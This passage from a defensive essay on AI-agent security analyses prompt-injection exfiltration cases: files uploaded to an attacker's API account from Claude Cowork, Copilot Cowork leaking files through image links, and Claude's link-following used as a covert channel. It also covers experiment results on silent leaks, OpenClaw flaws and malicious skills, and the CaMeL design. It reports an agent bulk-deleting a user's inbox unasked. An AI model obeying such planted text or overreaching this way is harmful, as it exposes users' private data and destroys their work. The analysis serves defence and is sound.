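Google mainly chose the remaining option, human approval, along with its filters. Approval keeps all the features but depends on the user knowing what she is agreeing to, and SafeBreach's later attack exploited that dependence.

The deputy explanation suggests tying Gemini's rights to what the user has asked for. Gemini could read the calendar when she asked about her events, but would have no rights when she thanked it. If separate software set these rights from her words alone, the planted text could not have affected them, and the windows would have stayed shut without a confirmation prompt.

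It would become harder if she asked Gemini to heat the house whenever her calendar showed her at home. Gemini would then need permission to read the calendar and control the boiler, and event titles would legitimately affect the temperature. A stranger could heat an empty house by inviting her to a dinner at her own address. The researchers' double simulation would detect that the invitation had changed what Gemini did, but it would detect the same change for every genuine dinner. Limiting the temperature and heating hours would at least keep the bill small.

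## Claude Cowork and the outbound channels that stayed open

Willison considers the outbound channel the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove without making an agent much less useful. In 2026, researchers got private data out of three products whose makers had already restricted that channel.

The first was Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released as a research preview in January. According to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026), it can read and analyse files on a user's computer and create new ones. The code that Claude writes runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer, where it can read only the folder she picks and connect only to domains on an approved list. An agent misled by planted text should therefore be unable to send her files to a stranger's website.

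### Uploading to a stranger's account

The approved list included the address of Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. The API also stores files. Each upload request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer, and the API saves the file to that customer's account.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor two days after the launch, demonstrates the consequence. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property records. She also uploads a document she found online that poses as a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. The document contains an instruction in text too small and pale to see. When she asks for an analysis, Claude uploads the largest file in the folder to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. Cowork never asks her to approve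 anything, and the file, which contains financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, arrives in the attacker's account.

PromptArmor ran this attack on Haiku, a smaller Claude model. In a second test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route.

Johann Rehberger had already found this route in the web version of Claude, as he explains in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The name of the default network setting there, "Package managers only", suggests that Claude can reach only sites that supply software to programmers, but Anthropic's API was first on its list of allowed sites. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme, then reversed that decision five days later. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had still not fixed the flaw when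 it launched Cowork.

Anthropic advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and quoted Willison's view that it is unfair to tell people who do not program to watch for such actions. To notice the attack in the demonstration, the user would have had to expand the record of a command and realise that the key in it was not hers.

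### Anthropic's repair

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported within days that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, explains that the company had treated its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. The software that enforced the list let the upload through, as designed, because it was addressed to the API. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function that anyone can reach through it.

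Another program inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that machine for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check runs on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Close had a similar objection to access lists.

Rehberger had proposed the same restriction in October, allowing Claude to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. It limits users very little. Someone with a second Anthropic account can presumably no longer use its key inside Cowork, but few people would want to.

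The repair has two limits. First, the check runs inside the virtual machine, so it presumably would not survive an agent that gained full control there. Anthropic says that two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would. Second, the check covers only the machine's own traffic. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the network controls entirely, which Anthropic documents but users can easily miss.

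Anthropic writes that its model-level defences could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. In Rehberger's case, however, Claude refused his planted text for some time after one early success, apparently because the text contained a visible API key. This slowed him down, but he could keep trying, and the text succeeded again after he reworked it.

### A message to oneself

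Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent in the Microsoft 365 office suite, works with its user's permissions and can read almost everything she can. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before sending an email or a Teams chat message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) reported in May that it does not ask when the user is the recipient, and that she cannot change this.

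A message to oneself can leak data even though nobody else can read it. Teams and Outlook load images from outside websites when the user opens a message, and a request for an image can carry data in its address. Copilot Cowork can obtain links that let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. PromptArmor's planted text led the agent to post the user a message with images whose addresses contained such links to her files. When she opened the message, the attacker's server received the links, and he could download the files.

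A link of this kind is a capability in Hardy's sense, but one that Copilot Cowork could create on request and anyone could use.

The planted text took up five lines of an 81-line skill file, and the attack succeeded in all five trials. Copilot was choosing between two Claude models at the time. The attack also worked when PromptArmor selected the more advanced one, Opus 4.7, and the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. Five trials of one attack cannot establish a general success rate, but they show that a recent, capable model may follow planted text every time.

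The agent's activity log never displayed the message's contents, so the user could not have caught it there. Many people would also schedule a task like the one in the demonstration, a review of the week's work, to run unattended, and it could then leak new files every week.

PromptArmor describes this as a design risk rather than a specific bug, and it reports no fix from Microsoft. It advises administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, where companies store shared documents. Users of those sites could then view files only in a browser and could not print them or open them in Word or Excel, which is a lot to give up to close one route. PromptArmor also found a separate flaw that let code in Copilot Cowork's sandbox reach outside servers. According to *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, PromptArmor reported this flaw on 24 June, and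 Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

### Spelling out a name with links

In its chat app, Claude can draw on memories of earlier conversations and open web pages with its web fetch tool. Anthropic had foreseen that an attacker might plant instructions for Claude to add private data to a web address and visit it, which is how Gemini leaked the meeting titles. When the tool came out for developers, Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic did not let Claude construct addresses itself. In the chat app, Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned.

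Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on a page it had already opened, an exception that Willison (2026) described in July 2026. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a plausible reason for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one at a time. Paul's site had generated all the addresses, so Claude constructed none, but the order in which Claude followed the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

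Choosing one of 26 links conveys log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, enough for one letter, so sending a twelve-letter name takes twelve ordinary requests to read a page. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's blog post *The Read-Only Lie* makes the general point that a read-only tool still sends data out, because the path of each address it requests carries information.

Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links on pages it has fetched. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. The fix is a simple form of provenance tracking, since it depends on where an address came from rather than where it leads. Claude therefore can't follow a reference in an article unless the user pastes the address or a search returns it. An attacker who controlled all ten results of a search could still learn log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information from which one Claude chose, though few attackers could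 arrange that.

### An experiment on unseen leaks

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay measured how often planted text makes an agent send data out without any sign of this in its answer. Their test agent automatically loaded any page whose address the user mentioned, and the user always asked it to summarise the page. The agent had secret data in its context and a tool for making web requests. It ran on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model that is small by current standards.

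The researchers placed instructions in one of four parts of the page: the title, the description that websites supply for previews, the body or the text of a link. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the agent to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

Data reached the researchers' collection server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so checking its answers would have missed the theft. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted that server. Splitting the secret worked less often (185 of 240 runs) than sending it whole (238 of 240), because the longer instructions gave the small model more chances to fail.

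Splitting the secret makes each request look less suspicious. The researchers report that the first request revealed sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with a whole secret but 26.3% with a split one. They report a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests in split mode. That cannot be right under their own definition, because any run that counts after one request must also count after three. A drop from splitting is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

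They then tested defences on the easiest combination, in which the text was in the body of a page that the agent loaded directly and the secret was sent whole.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Markers around outside text | 30 of 30 |
| An instruction to ignore commands in web content | 20 of 30 |
| Markers and instruction together | 17 of 30 |
| A list of approved domains | 0 of 30 |

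With the approved list in place, the model still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt. Filters that searched the requests for keywords or random-looking strings also let nothing through, but those results are harder to interpret because the model made no attempts with one of the filters. Lan and colleagues suggest that it avoided random-looking text when that filter was active, although their description of the filter doesn't indicate that the model knew about it.

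The researchers acknowledge that their experiment favours the attacker, because the secrets were in plain view and the agent had only minimal instructions. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested no other models. PromptArmor's five successes with Claude are consistent with that argument, though malicious instructions are easier to hide in a skill file, which normally contains instructions, than on a web page.

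The approved list got its perfect score in a test where the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on it, so the score doesn't show that the list would stop an attack through an approved domain. Cowork also had an approved list, and the upload got through because the attacker used a domain that was on it. Lan and colleagues recognise this gap, and mention compromised legitimate sites and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere.

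### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A company can also switch off most outbound channels instead of filtering them. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, in February 2026. VPNCentral's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Limits Web Access* reports that OpenAI's release notes listed it as generally available on 4 June. Users of personal accounts, including free ones, can turn it on themselves.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits outbound network requests, which disables or restricts some useful features. Jungco, in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, lists them: web browsing, file downloads, some image features, network access from the Canvas editor, the Deep Research tool and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own.

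OpenAI warns that planted text could still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, through an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page, and affect its behaviour or the accuracy of its answer. Connected apps may also remain available. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, a company's administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, staff may use in this mode. If an administrator left an email app's sending function on, an attacker could try to use it through planted text.

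OpenAI says the setting is intended for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stronger protection, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the intended users as people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

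Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it limits the outbound channel with fixed rules rather than with another AI system that an attacker could also mislead. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The mode is of little use to someone who wants an agent to work across her apps, since it restricts the features that let ChatGPT do so.

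### Closing a channel or naming a recipient

The strongest evidence for the trifecta explanation is that all three products leaked through outbound channels, the part Willison would remove. He had already counted images and links among them in June 2025, a year before the Copilot and web fetch leaks. His remedy also works when nobody can say whose instruction the agent is following. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to give a prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine steps with a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the employee had entered the prompt, checking the agent's rights against the employee's would have found nothing wrong, but blocking unknown destinations would have stopped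 the theft.

But a designer can't tell from the phrase "a way to communicate externally" which channels exist. Taken literally, it covers every cloud-based agent, because the agent must send the user's text to the company's servers for the model to process, which nobody would call theft. The risk depends on whether an attacker can receive the data, and a list of domains is enough to determine this only if each domain belongs entirely to one trusted party.

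In 2025, Willison collected two other examples of approved domains that outsiders could use to receive data. The approved list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service for recording web requests, where anyone could set up an address and read what arrived. Salesforce's agent could show images from a domain that the company had let expire, and researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected its list and then restricted the links its agent could generate.

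Under the deputy explanation, the fix is to tie permission to send to the user's own account instead of a domain name. Before the repair, Cowork's permission to reach the API was ambient authority, since it covered requests carrying any account's key. The session token turned it into something much closer to a capability for a single account. The user can still do everything she had a reason to do.

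The deputy explanation does not fit the Cowork attack perfectly, however. The attacker was entitled to put files in his own account and supplied the key for doing so, much as Hardy wanted users to supply a capability for the debugging file. The user had asked Claude to read her folder. Each step was legitimate on its own, and the harm came from combining them, so a rule about information flow describes the theft better than a rule about who may write where.

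Copilot Cowork is a harder case for the account rule. Its messages went to the user's own account, so binding the agent to that account would have changed nothing. Explaining the leak requires treating Teams or Outlook as another deputy, which fetched images from addresses that an attacker had chosen. Paul's website needed no account.

The deputy explanation, when extended to such helper programs, gives designers something specific to look for: any approved service that will make a request for whoever asks. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* describes a leak through one such service. The page showing Copilot's answers could load images only from approved domains, but these included Bing's image search, which would fetch any address it received and so relayed the stolen data. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports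 three more Copilot leaks, one of which used a background service that inspects new files in OneDrive and SharePoint and visits the links in them. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

### The four questions

The trifecta predicted the type of harm in all three main cases. Cowork could read private files, read strangers' documents, and reach the internet, so a user could have classified it as dangerous at launch. Rehberger's October report was more specific and identified the API and function that PromptArmor would later use. He found the route by asking whose account an upload could reach, though he referred readers to Willison's trifecta for the underlying problem.

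The trifecta distinguishes ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode from ChatGPT without it. It does not easily distinguish Cowork before the repair from Cowork afterwards, because both versions can send data out and they differ in who can receive it. The deputy explanation does distinguish them. It also explains the risk that remains in Lockdown Mode, where planted text can still direct whatever actions the user's administrator has left on.

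The trifecta's fix is to close the outbound channel, and Lockdown Mode comes closest to doing that. It might have prevented a leak like Paul's by restricting browsing, but the user would have lost live web pages and the agent. The account-bound token would have stopped the Cowork theft with almost no inconvenience to users, but would not have affected the other two. For Copilot Cowork, stopping messages written by the agent from loading outside images would be less disruptive than blocking downloads, because users would lose only an occasional picture.

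Requiring approval for messages to oneself would be less reliable. The user would need to see and understand the hidden image addresses, and nobody is present to do that when a scheduled task runs overnight.

Neither closing channels nor binding accounts would stop an attacker from changing the files themselves. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as fully editable or as editable without deletion. Read-only access would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, which only needed to read the files. But if the user had shared the property records as editable, an attacker could have used the same hidden text to instruct Claude to change a figure in a loan estimate. The approved list would not have stopped this, because it checks outgoing requests and the edit would not have made one.

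## OpenClaw: an agent with the whole computer

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that spread in early 2026. The user installs it on her own computer and sends it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can then read and write her files, run commands, fetch web pages and use any account whose login details she has given it. Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine and can read only the folder the user picks, but OpenClaw normally has neither limit.

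Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies agent platforms, dates its sudden growth to 29 January 2026, when the project adopted its present name. Within four days it had gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, and by late April it had more than 360,000. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, so the count measures interest rather than use. Much of the appeal was that people who do not program could install OpenClaw and talk to it in an app they already had.

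### One program with the user's rights

Li and colleagues describe the March 2026 version of OpenClaw as a single program that runs continuously. Its gateway, a small server, accepts connections from the user's browser and other software. The rest passes text to a language model of the user's choice, carries out the action the model proposes and returns the result. The program usually runs under the user's main login, so the model's commands can do whatever she could do by typing them herself. Its merged authority therefore extends beyond the apps she uses to her whole account.

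As in other agents, the model that reads the user's email also chooses the actions. OpenClaw's default settings don't limit how many steps the model may take in a row.

OpenClaw also keeps its memory in plain text files. SOUL.md describes how the agent should behave, and MEMORY.md collects what it has learned. The program loads both whenever it starts, so anyone who gets the agent to add a line to either file can influence the agent after a restart, even when the web page that contained the planted text is gone. API keys and other credentials are stored in plain text in the same part of the user's home folder, so a command that can read the user's files can also read the keys to their accounts.

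The main check on all this is an approval prompt for certain actions, such as running commands or deleting files. The user can choose "allow always" for a type of action. According to Li and colleagues, researchers found four ways to bypass the prompt. In one, OpenClaw remembered the user's approval for a command that starts another command, so an attacker could swap the inner command and run anything without a new prompt. The licence that Tymshare gave its compiler was too broad in much the same way.

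Penligent, a security company, reports that OpenClaw's security documentation assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That is a reasonable assumption about who gives the agent orders, but it leaves out the people who write what the agent reads, who have no rights on the computer.

### Attacks in early 2026

On 1 February 2026, MITRE, which maintains the CVE list of publicly known software flaws, published a record of a serious flaw in OpenClaw. According to *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), versions before 2026.1.29 took the gateway's address from a link and connected to it without asking the user, sending along the secret token that proves a user may control the agent. An attacker only had to get the user to click a link containing the address of the attacker's own server.

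According to GitLab, an attacker with the token could connect to the user's real gateway, change the settings that restrict the agent's tools, and run commands on her computer. Setting the gateway to accept connections only from the same computer did not prevent this, because her own browser made the outgoing connection.

The language model played no part in this attack, so training it to resist planted text would not have stopped it. The lethal trifecta describes what a model can read and send, and does not identify this weakness. The confused deputy fits better, although the deputy here is the browser rather than the model. The browser held the user's token and sent it to a destination an attacker had chosen, much as browsers attach login cookies to requests forged by malicious sites.

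The other main route was ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. A skill can include programs as well as written instructions, and Microsoft likens installing one to installing privileged code. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In February, the security company Koi Security disclosed a campaign it named ClawHavoc, after finding 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub (about 12%). Li and colleagues, who collected the published reports, give a later total of 1,184 malicious skills, but neither figure measures the number of victims.

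Most of the campaign relied on deceiving people with fake error messages that instructed them to paste in a command. The command installed Atomic Stealer, which collects browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Other skills attacked through the agent's own setup. A weather skill that looked harmless stole API keys from OpenClaw's configuration file, and another group did nothing until the user typed a particular request, then gave attackers a way to run commands.

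Hardy would have recognised the weather skill as a Trojan horse. It needed only to contact a weather service, but OpenClaw also let it read the keys. The term "confused deputy" fits the agent that installs and runs the skill better than the skill itself.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after installation. In each of its 141 tasks an agent uses third-party skills, and in 91 of them the skill's workflow contains something malicious. Ten of those 91 use unsafe skills that people had often downloaded from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. The user's request is always ordinary, such as editing a document. The main finding is that models often finish the task the user can see while treating the harmful steps as a normal part of the procedure, so a user who judges the agent by the finished document would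 notice nothing.

### Vulnerability numbers that belong to other products

Some published accounts of OpenClaw's flaws are wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a case study on OpenClaw, states that researchers had disclosed two critical flaws in the agent by January 2026, CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-6514. The official records assign both numbers to other software.

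NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database published on 13 June, concerns MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. The other CVE number belongs to the mcp-remote package, according to MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), published on 9 July. Both records were published months before Clawdbot's first release. The severity scores in the survey, 9.4 and 9.6 out of 10, match the official ones, so Qi and colleagues seem to have attached real records to the wrong product.

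*ASTELD* contains a subtler error. Li and colleagues use the number CVE-2026-25253 for an attack called ClawJacked, in which a malicious web page guesses its way into the gateway because OpenClaw does not limit repeated attempts from the same computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* describes no guessing, only a token sent to an address in a link. The paper apparently merges two flaws. Both let a website take over the agent, but limiting repeated attempts would fix only the one that depends on guessing.

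Some users had set the gateway to accept connections from anywhere on the internet. Qi and colleagues report more than 900 gateways that required no login. Li and colleagues report about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet in late March, of which more than 15,000 had a known flaw that would let an attacker run code. These counts use different dates and criteria, and Li and colleagues took theirs from a security company and a press report, so comparing them does not show how quickly the problem grew.

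### Microsoft's analysis and a later reading of it

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely*, published on 19 February 2026, explains more fully why the design is risky. OpenClaw has two supply chains, one for code (skills) and one for instructions (any outside text the agent reads). Both feed a single loop that runs with valid credentials. Microsoft calls this the core risk and concludes that people should treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials".

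They divide what needs protection into identity, execution and persistence. Identity means the tokens the agent uses for mail, code and other services. Execution covers the tools that change something, and persistence covers the ways a change can outlast the current run, such as saved instructions and scheduled tasks.

A hypothetical attack shows how these combine. An attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub, and a developer or the agent itself installs it. The skill reads the agent's stored tokens and alters its saved instructions. With the tokens, the attacker can use the victim's services through their normal interfaces, where his activity resembles legitimate automation. He then changes settings, for example by adding a scheduled task or leaving a tool permanently approved, so that he keeps control even if the malicious skill is deleted.

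Microsoft also considers Moltbook, a social network where agents read and post. Many agents check it on a schedule, so one post with planted instructions can reach all of them. The harm depends on how much authority each agent has and how strictly its tools are controlled. Qi and colleagues report a more conventional failure at Moltbook, where a misconfigured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, including API keys and private messages, within days of the site's launch on 28 January.

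Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. It says anyone who must try the agent should use a virtual machine or a separate device, with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data. They should also restrict its outgoing connections to known destinations, check its saved instructions regularly and be ready to rebuild it. Microsoft suggests that the right decision for most organisations may be not to use it.

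Li and colleagues write that Microsoft identifies a "lethal trifecta" in OpenClaw, but Microsoft never uses Willison's phrase. They also attribute to Microsoft a finding that most users choose "allow always" for convenience, which is not in the post. They rely on this supposed finding when they rate OpenClaw as far more autonomous in practice than in design. The behaviour is plausible, since Invariant Labs said the same of many Claude Desktop users, but Microsoft's post does not establish it.

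Their version of the trifecta is also wider than Willison's, because it counts any ability to communicate with outside services or act on them. It therefore covers an agent that installs software or alters settings after reading a malicious page. Meta made a similar change in its Rule of Two. The wider definition is somewhat harder to check than the original.

### A test that every run fails

Willison's definition correctly classifies OpenClaw as dangerous, and Qi and colleagues call the combination it describes structural rather than incidental. But the definition also classifies almost everything the agent does as dangerous.

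Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to summarise an article, save the receipts in her email, and delete old newsletters. In each job the agent can read her files, including its stored memory and credentials. It can also send data out, because it can run any command and many commands can open a network connection. Each job also exposes it to text that strangers wrote. Even a job that involves no outside text, such as renaming her photos, begins by loading memory files that may contain text from an earlier web page. All three parts of the trifecta are present every time, so checking for them does not help her decide which job to supervise.

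It also doesn't show which part to remove. Without private data, the assistant would know nothing about its user. Without untrusted content, it couldn't read web pages, email, or messages from anyone else. Willison would normally cut the outbound channel, but disabling OpenClaw's tool for sending mail isn't enough, because a command could send the data instead. Someone would have to block connections using controls outside the program, while still allowing the chat app through which the user talks to her agent.

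*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, describes a developer who asks OpenClaw to summarise recent GitHub issues and update a project's documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside server and delete the project's version history. Blocking the server's address would keep the credentials from reaching it but wouldn't stop the deletion.

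### Pairs of source and right

The confused deputy explanation allows a finer analysis because it connects each right the agent uses to the person whose text led to its use. Chen and colleagues use the term differently. They list "tool misuse (confused deputy)" separately from indirect prompt injection and define it as an agent using a tool beyond its intended purpose. Their whole GitHub scenario is a confused deputy problem in Hardy's sense, because a stranger's issue leads the agent to use rights the stranger lacks.

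Suppose the agent has six rights: to read files, change files, send messages, delete email, make web requests and run commands. It receives text from people who send email, people who write web pages, and people who publish skills. Pairing these three sources with the six rights gives 18 combinations. None of these outsiders has any of the six rights on the user's computer, so all 18 combinations count as risks under the deputy explanation, which at this level does no better than the trifecta.

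It does better when she considers what each job needs. Her instruction already covers reading the article or the mailbox, so the table lists only the right that outside text needs to influence.

| Job | Lethal trifecta | Pair the job needs | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an article | Present | Web page and sending a message to the user | Put false claims in the summary, or leak data through an image link |
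| Save receipts from email | Present | Email and changing files, in one folder | Add a forged receipt |
| Delete old newsletters | Present | Email and deleting email | Get other messages deleted |

Each job needs only one pair, so the other 17 could be off while it runs. The table also helps her rank the jobs. She can correct a forged receipt in a folder, but a lost message from her lawyer may be gone for good, so the newsletter job deserves more supervision. The deputy explanation separates these cases, but the ranking depends on her judgement of the harm.

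The right to run commands undermines this arrangement because it includes most of the other rights. A command can read and change files or make a web request, and because the credentials are in plain text, it can also find and use the keys to her mail account. If a job needs the pair of web page and running commands, allowing that pair allows almost everything an outsider could ask for. Many skills come with helper scripts, so even a job that looks modest may need it. For those jobs the deputy explanation again flags everything, though it shows which right to remove first.

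Saved memory weakens the list of pairs, as it weakened Meta's idea of a fresh session. If a web page causes the agent to write an instruction into MEMORY.md, and the software later records only that the instruction came from memory, the pair no longer includes the page's author.

As Li and colleagues describe it, OpenClaw cannot enforce such a list. The security company CertiK recommended that each skill declare in advance what it needs, as Android apps do, but Li and colleagues found no agent platform that enforces this in its basic design. Declarations would have caught the weather skill if it had asked only for internet access and then tried to read the keys. They would help less with a mail skill, which has good reason to ask for access to the mailbox.

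Zhuang and colleagues make a similar point about testing. Two people running the same model in the same framework may face different risks, because one has given it a read-only folder and the other has left browser sessions and API keys within its reach. A workflow that deletes project files fails against the first setup and may succeed against the second. They infer this from how agents work, and it suggests that no single safety score for OpenClaw would apply to all its users.

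### An inbox deleted without an attacker

In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent bulk-deleted a researcher's email. The lethal trifecta does not cover this kind of accident, because no attacker had planted an instruction and the agent sent no data to anyone. Hardy's explanation does not cover it either, because the researcher had the right to delete the messages.

This case might fit only the broadest definition discussed earlier, which counts an agent's use of rights that the user has but left out of her request. Under that definition, the agent is a deputy confused about its own user's wishes. Stretching the term this far makes it less useful, because the remedy for a confused deputy is to find out who is making the request, and here that was known.

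The repairs that the two explanations suggest can still help. Microsoft's advice to keep OpenClaw away from primary accounts would have put the researcher's main mailbox out of reach. The deputy's list of pairs would have done the same during any job that did not involve deleting mail. If the job was to clean up the mailbox, neither would have helped, because the agent needed the right to delete mail.

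In that case, the protection has to limit the damage. OpenClaw's default settings let the agent continue indefinitely, so one misunderstanding can repeat across thousands of messages. If the software stopped after every 20 deletions and asked the user, an error would delete at most 20 messages. But clearing 2,000 newsletters would then take 100 approvals, and she would soon look for the "allow always" button. Moving messages to a trash folder that the agent can't empty is less work for her, since she can approve the whole job once and still recover the messages. Following Microsoft's advice to back up the agent's state would not restore anything in a mail account.

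### The four questions

People had used both explanations to warn about agents like OpenClaw before it existed, but the first documented attacks mostly worked in other ways. The stolen token and the fake error messages did not depend on a model obeying planted text. Qi and colleagues do list prompt injection among the ways attackers stole credentials from OpenClaw users, but only in general terms. The losses were mostly keys and passwords, as the trifecta explanation predicted. The deputy explanation covers the token theft if the browser is treated as the deputy, and the malicious skills are examples of Hardy's other problem, the Trojan horse.

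Under the trifecta explanation, OpenClaw is riskier on a personal laptop than on a separate machine with no private data. But two setups on the same laptop count as equally risky if both can read the user's files and reach the internet, even when only one can also run commands. The confused deputy explanation can distinguish them, provided someone has listed each setup's rights and does not treat all rights as equal.

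Microsoft's isolation is the surest fix that follows from the trifecta, since it removes the private data along with the user's own accounts. It also protects against malicious skills and most accidents. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* likewise concludes that OpenClaw is a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. But most people want a personal agent to handle their own mail and files, which a sandboxed one can't do. A case study by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, is more open to experimentation. It recommends giving the agent as few rights as possible and warns that users must add the protections themselves, which is hard for the people OpenClaw attracted because it needed no technical skill.

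NanoClaw, an offshoot of OpenClaw, takes a middle course consistent with the deputy explanation. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and folders the user has added. A hostile receipt could still make an agent leak or damage the receipts folder, but the agent could not reach the rest of her documents or the keys in her home folder. She would have to decide in advance what each agent can access, and an agent that files receipts could not answer a question about her tax return until she added the folder containing it.

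## CaMeL for computer use: fixing the plan before the screen is read

NanoClaw's user has to decide in advance what each agent can reach. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), derives the limits from each request instead. A model that has read only the user's request writes the whole plan. Ordinary software then carries it out and tracks where every piece of data came from.

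### How CaMeL works

CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use the tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output as text and can only refer to it by a label, for instance to have "email summary 1" shown to the user.

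This keeps hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions, but the DeepMind researchers found a gap. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the address in the notes, and anyone who can add text to them may get that model to return a different address. The agent then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to a stranger.

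CaMeL closes the gap by tracking data as well as separating the models:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When a step needs a detail from an email or a file, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
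4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a few lines of code, checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Bob's address is now labeled as coming from the notes. If the email policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops before sending the document, and the user can approve or reject the address.

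The labels can be fine-grained. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a calendar event, whose readers may be the user and the people she invited. Its description may count as trusted if she wrote it and as untrusted if someone else did. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models the labels mathematically, so a designer can prove which results a change in the untrusted text could affect.

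The fixed program and the source labels address the confused deputy problem, because the actions come only from the user's words and the labels record who supplied each detail. The reader labels address the lethal trifecta. An agent can hold private data, take in strangers' text and send messages in one session because the interpreter limits who can receive each piece of data. The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, but they describe a piece of data, whereas Hardy's capabilities granted a right to a resource.

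CaMeL also avoids the main drawback of the privilege-drop rule, under which an agent loses its rights once it has read a stranger's message. CaMeL's planner never reads the message, so the agent can still put an invoice's due date in the calendar if the calendar's policy accepts a date from an email.

### What the policies block

Payments show what the labels cost. Nikolaou and colleagues write the rule for sending money as

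**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

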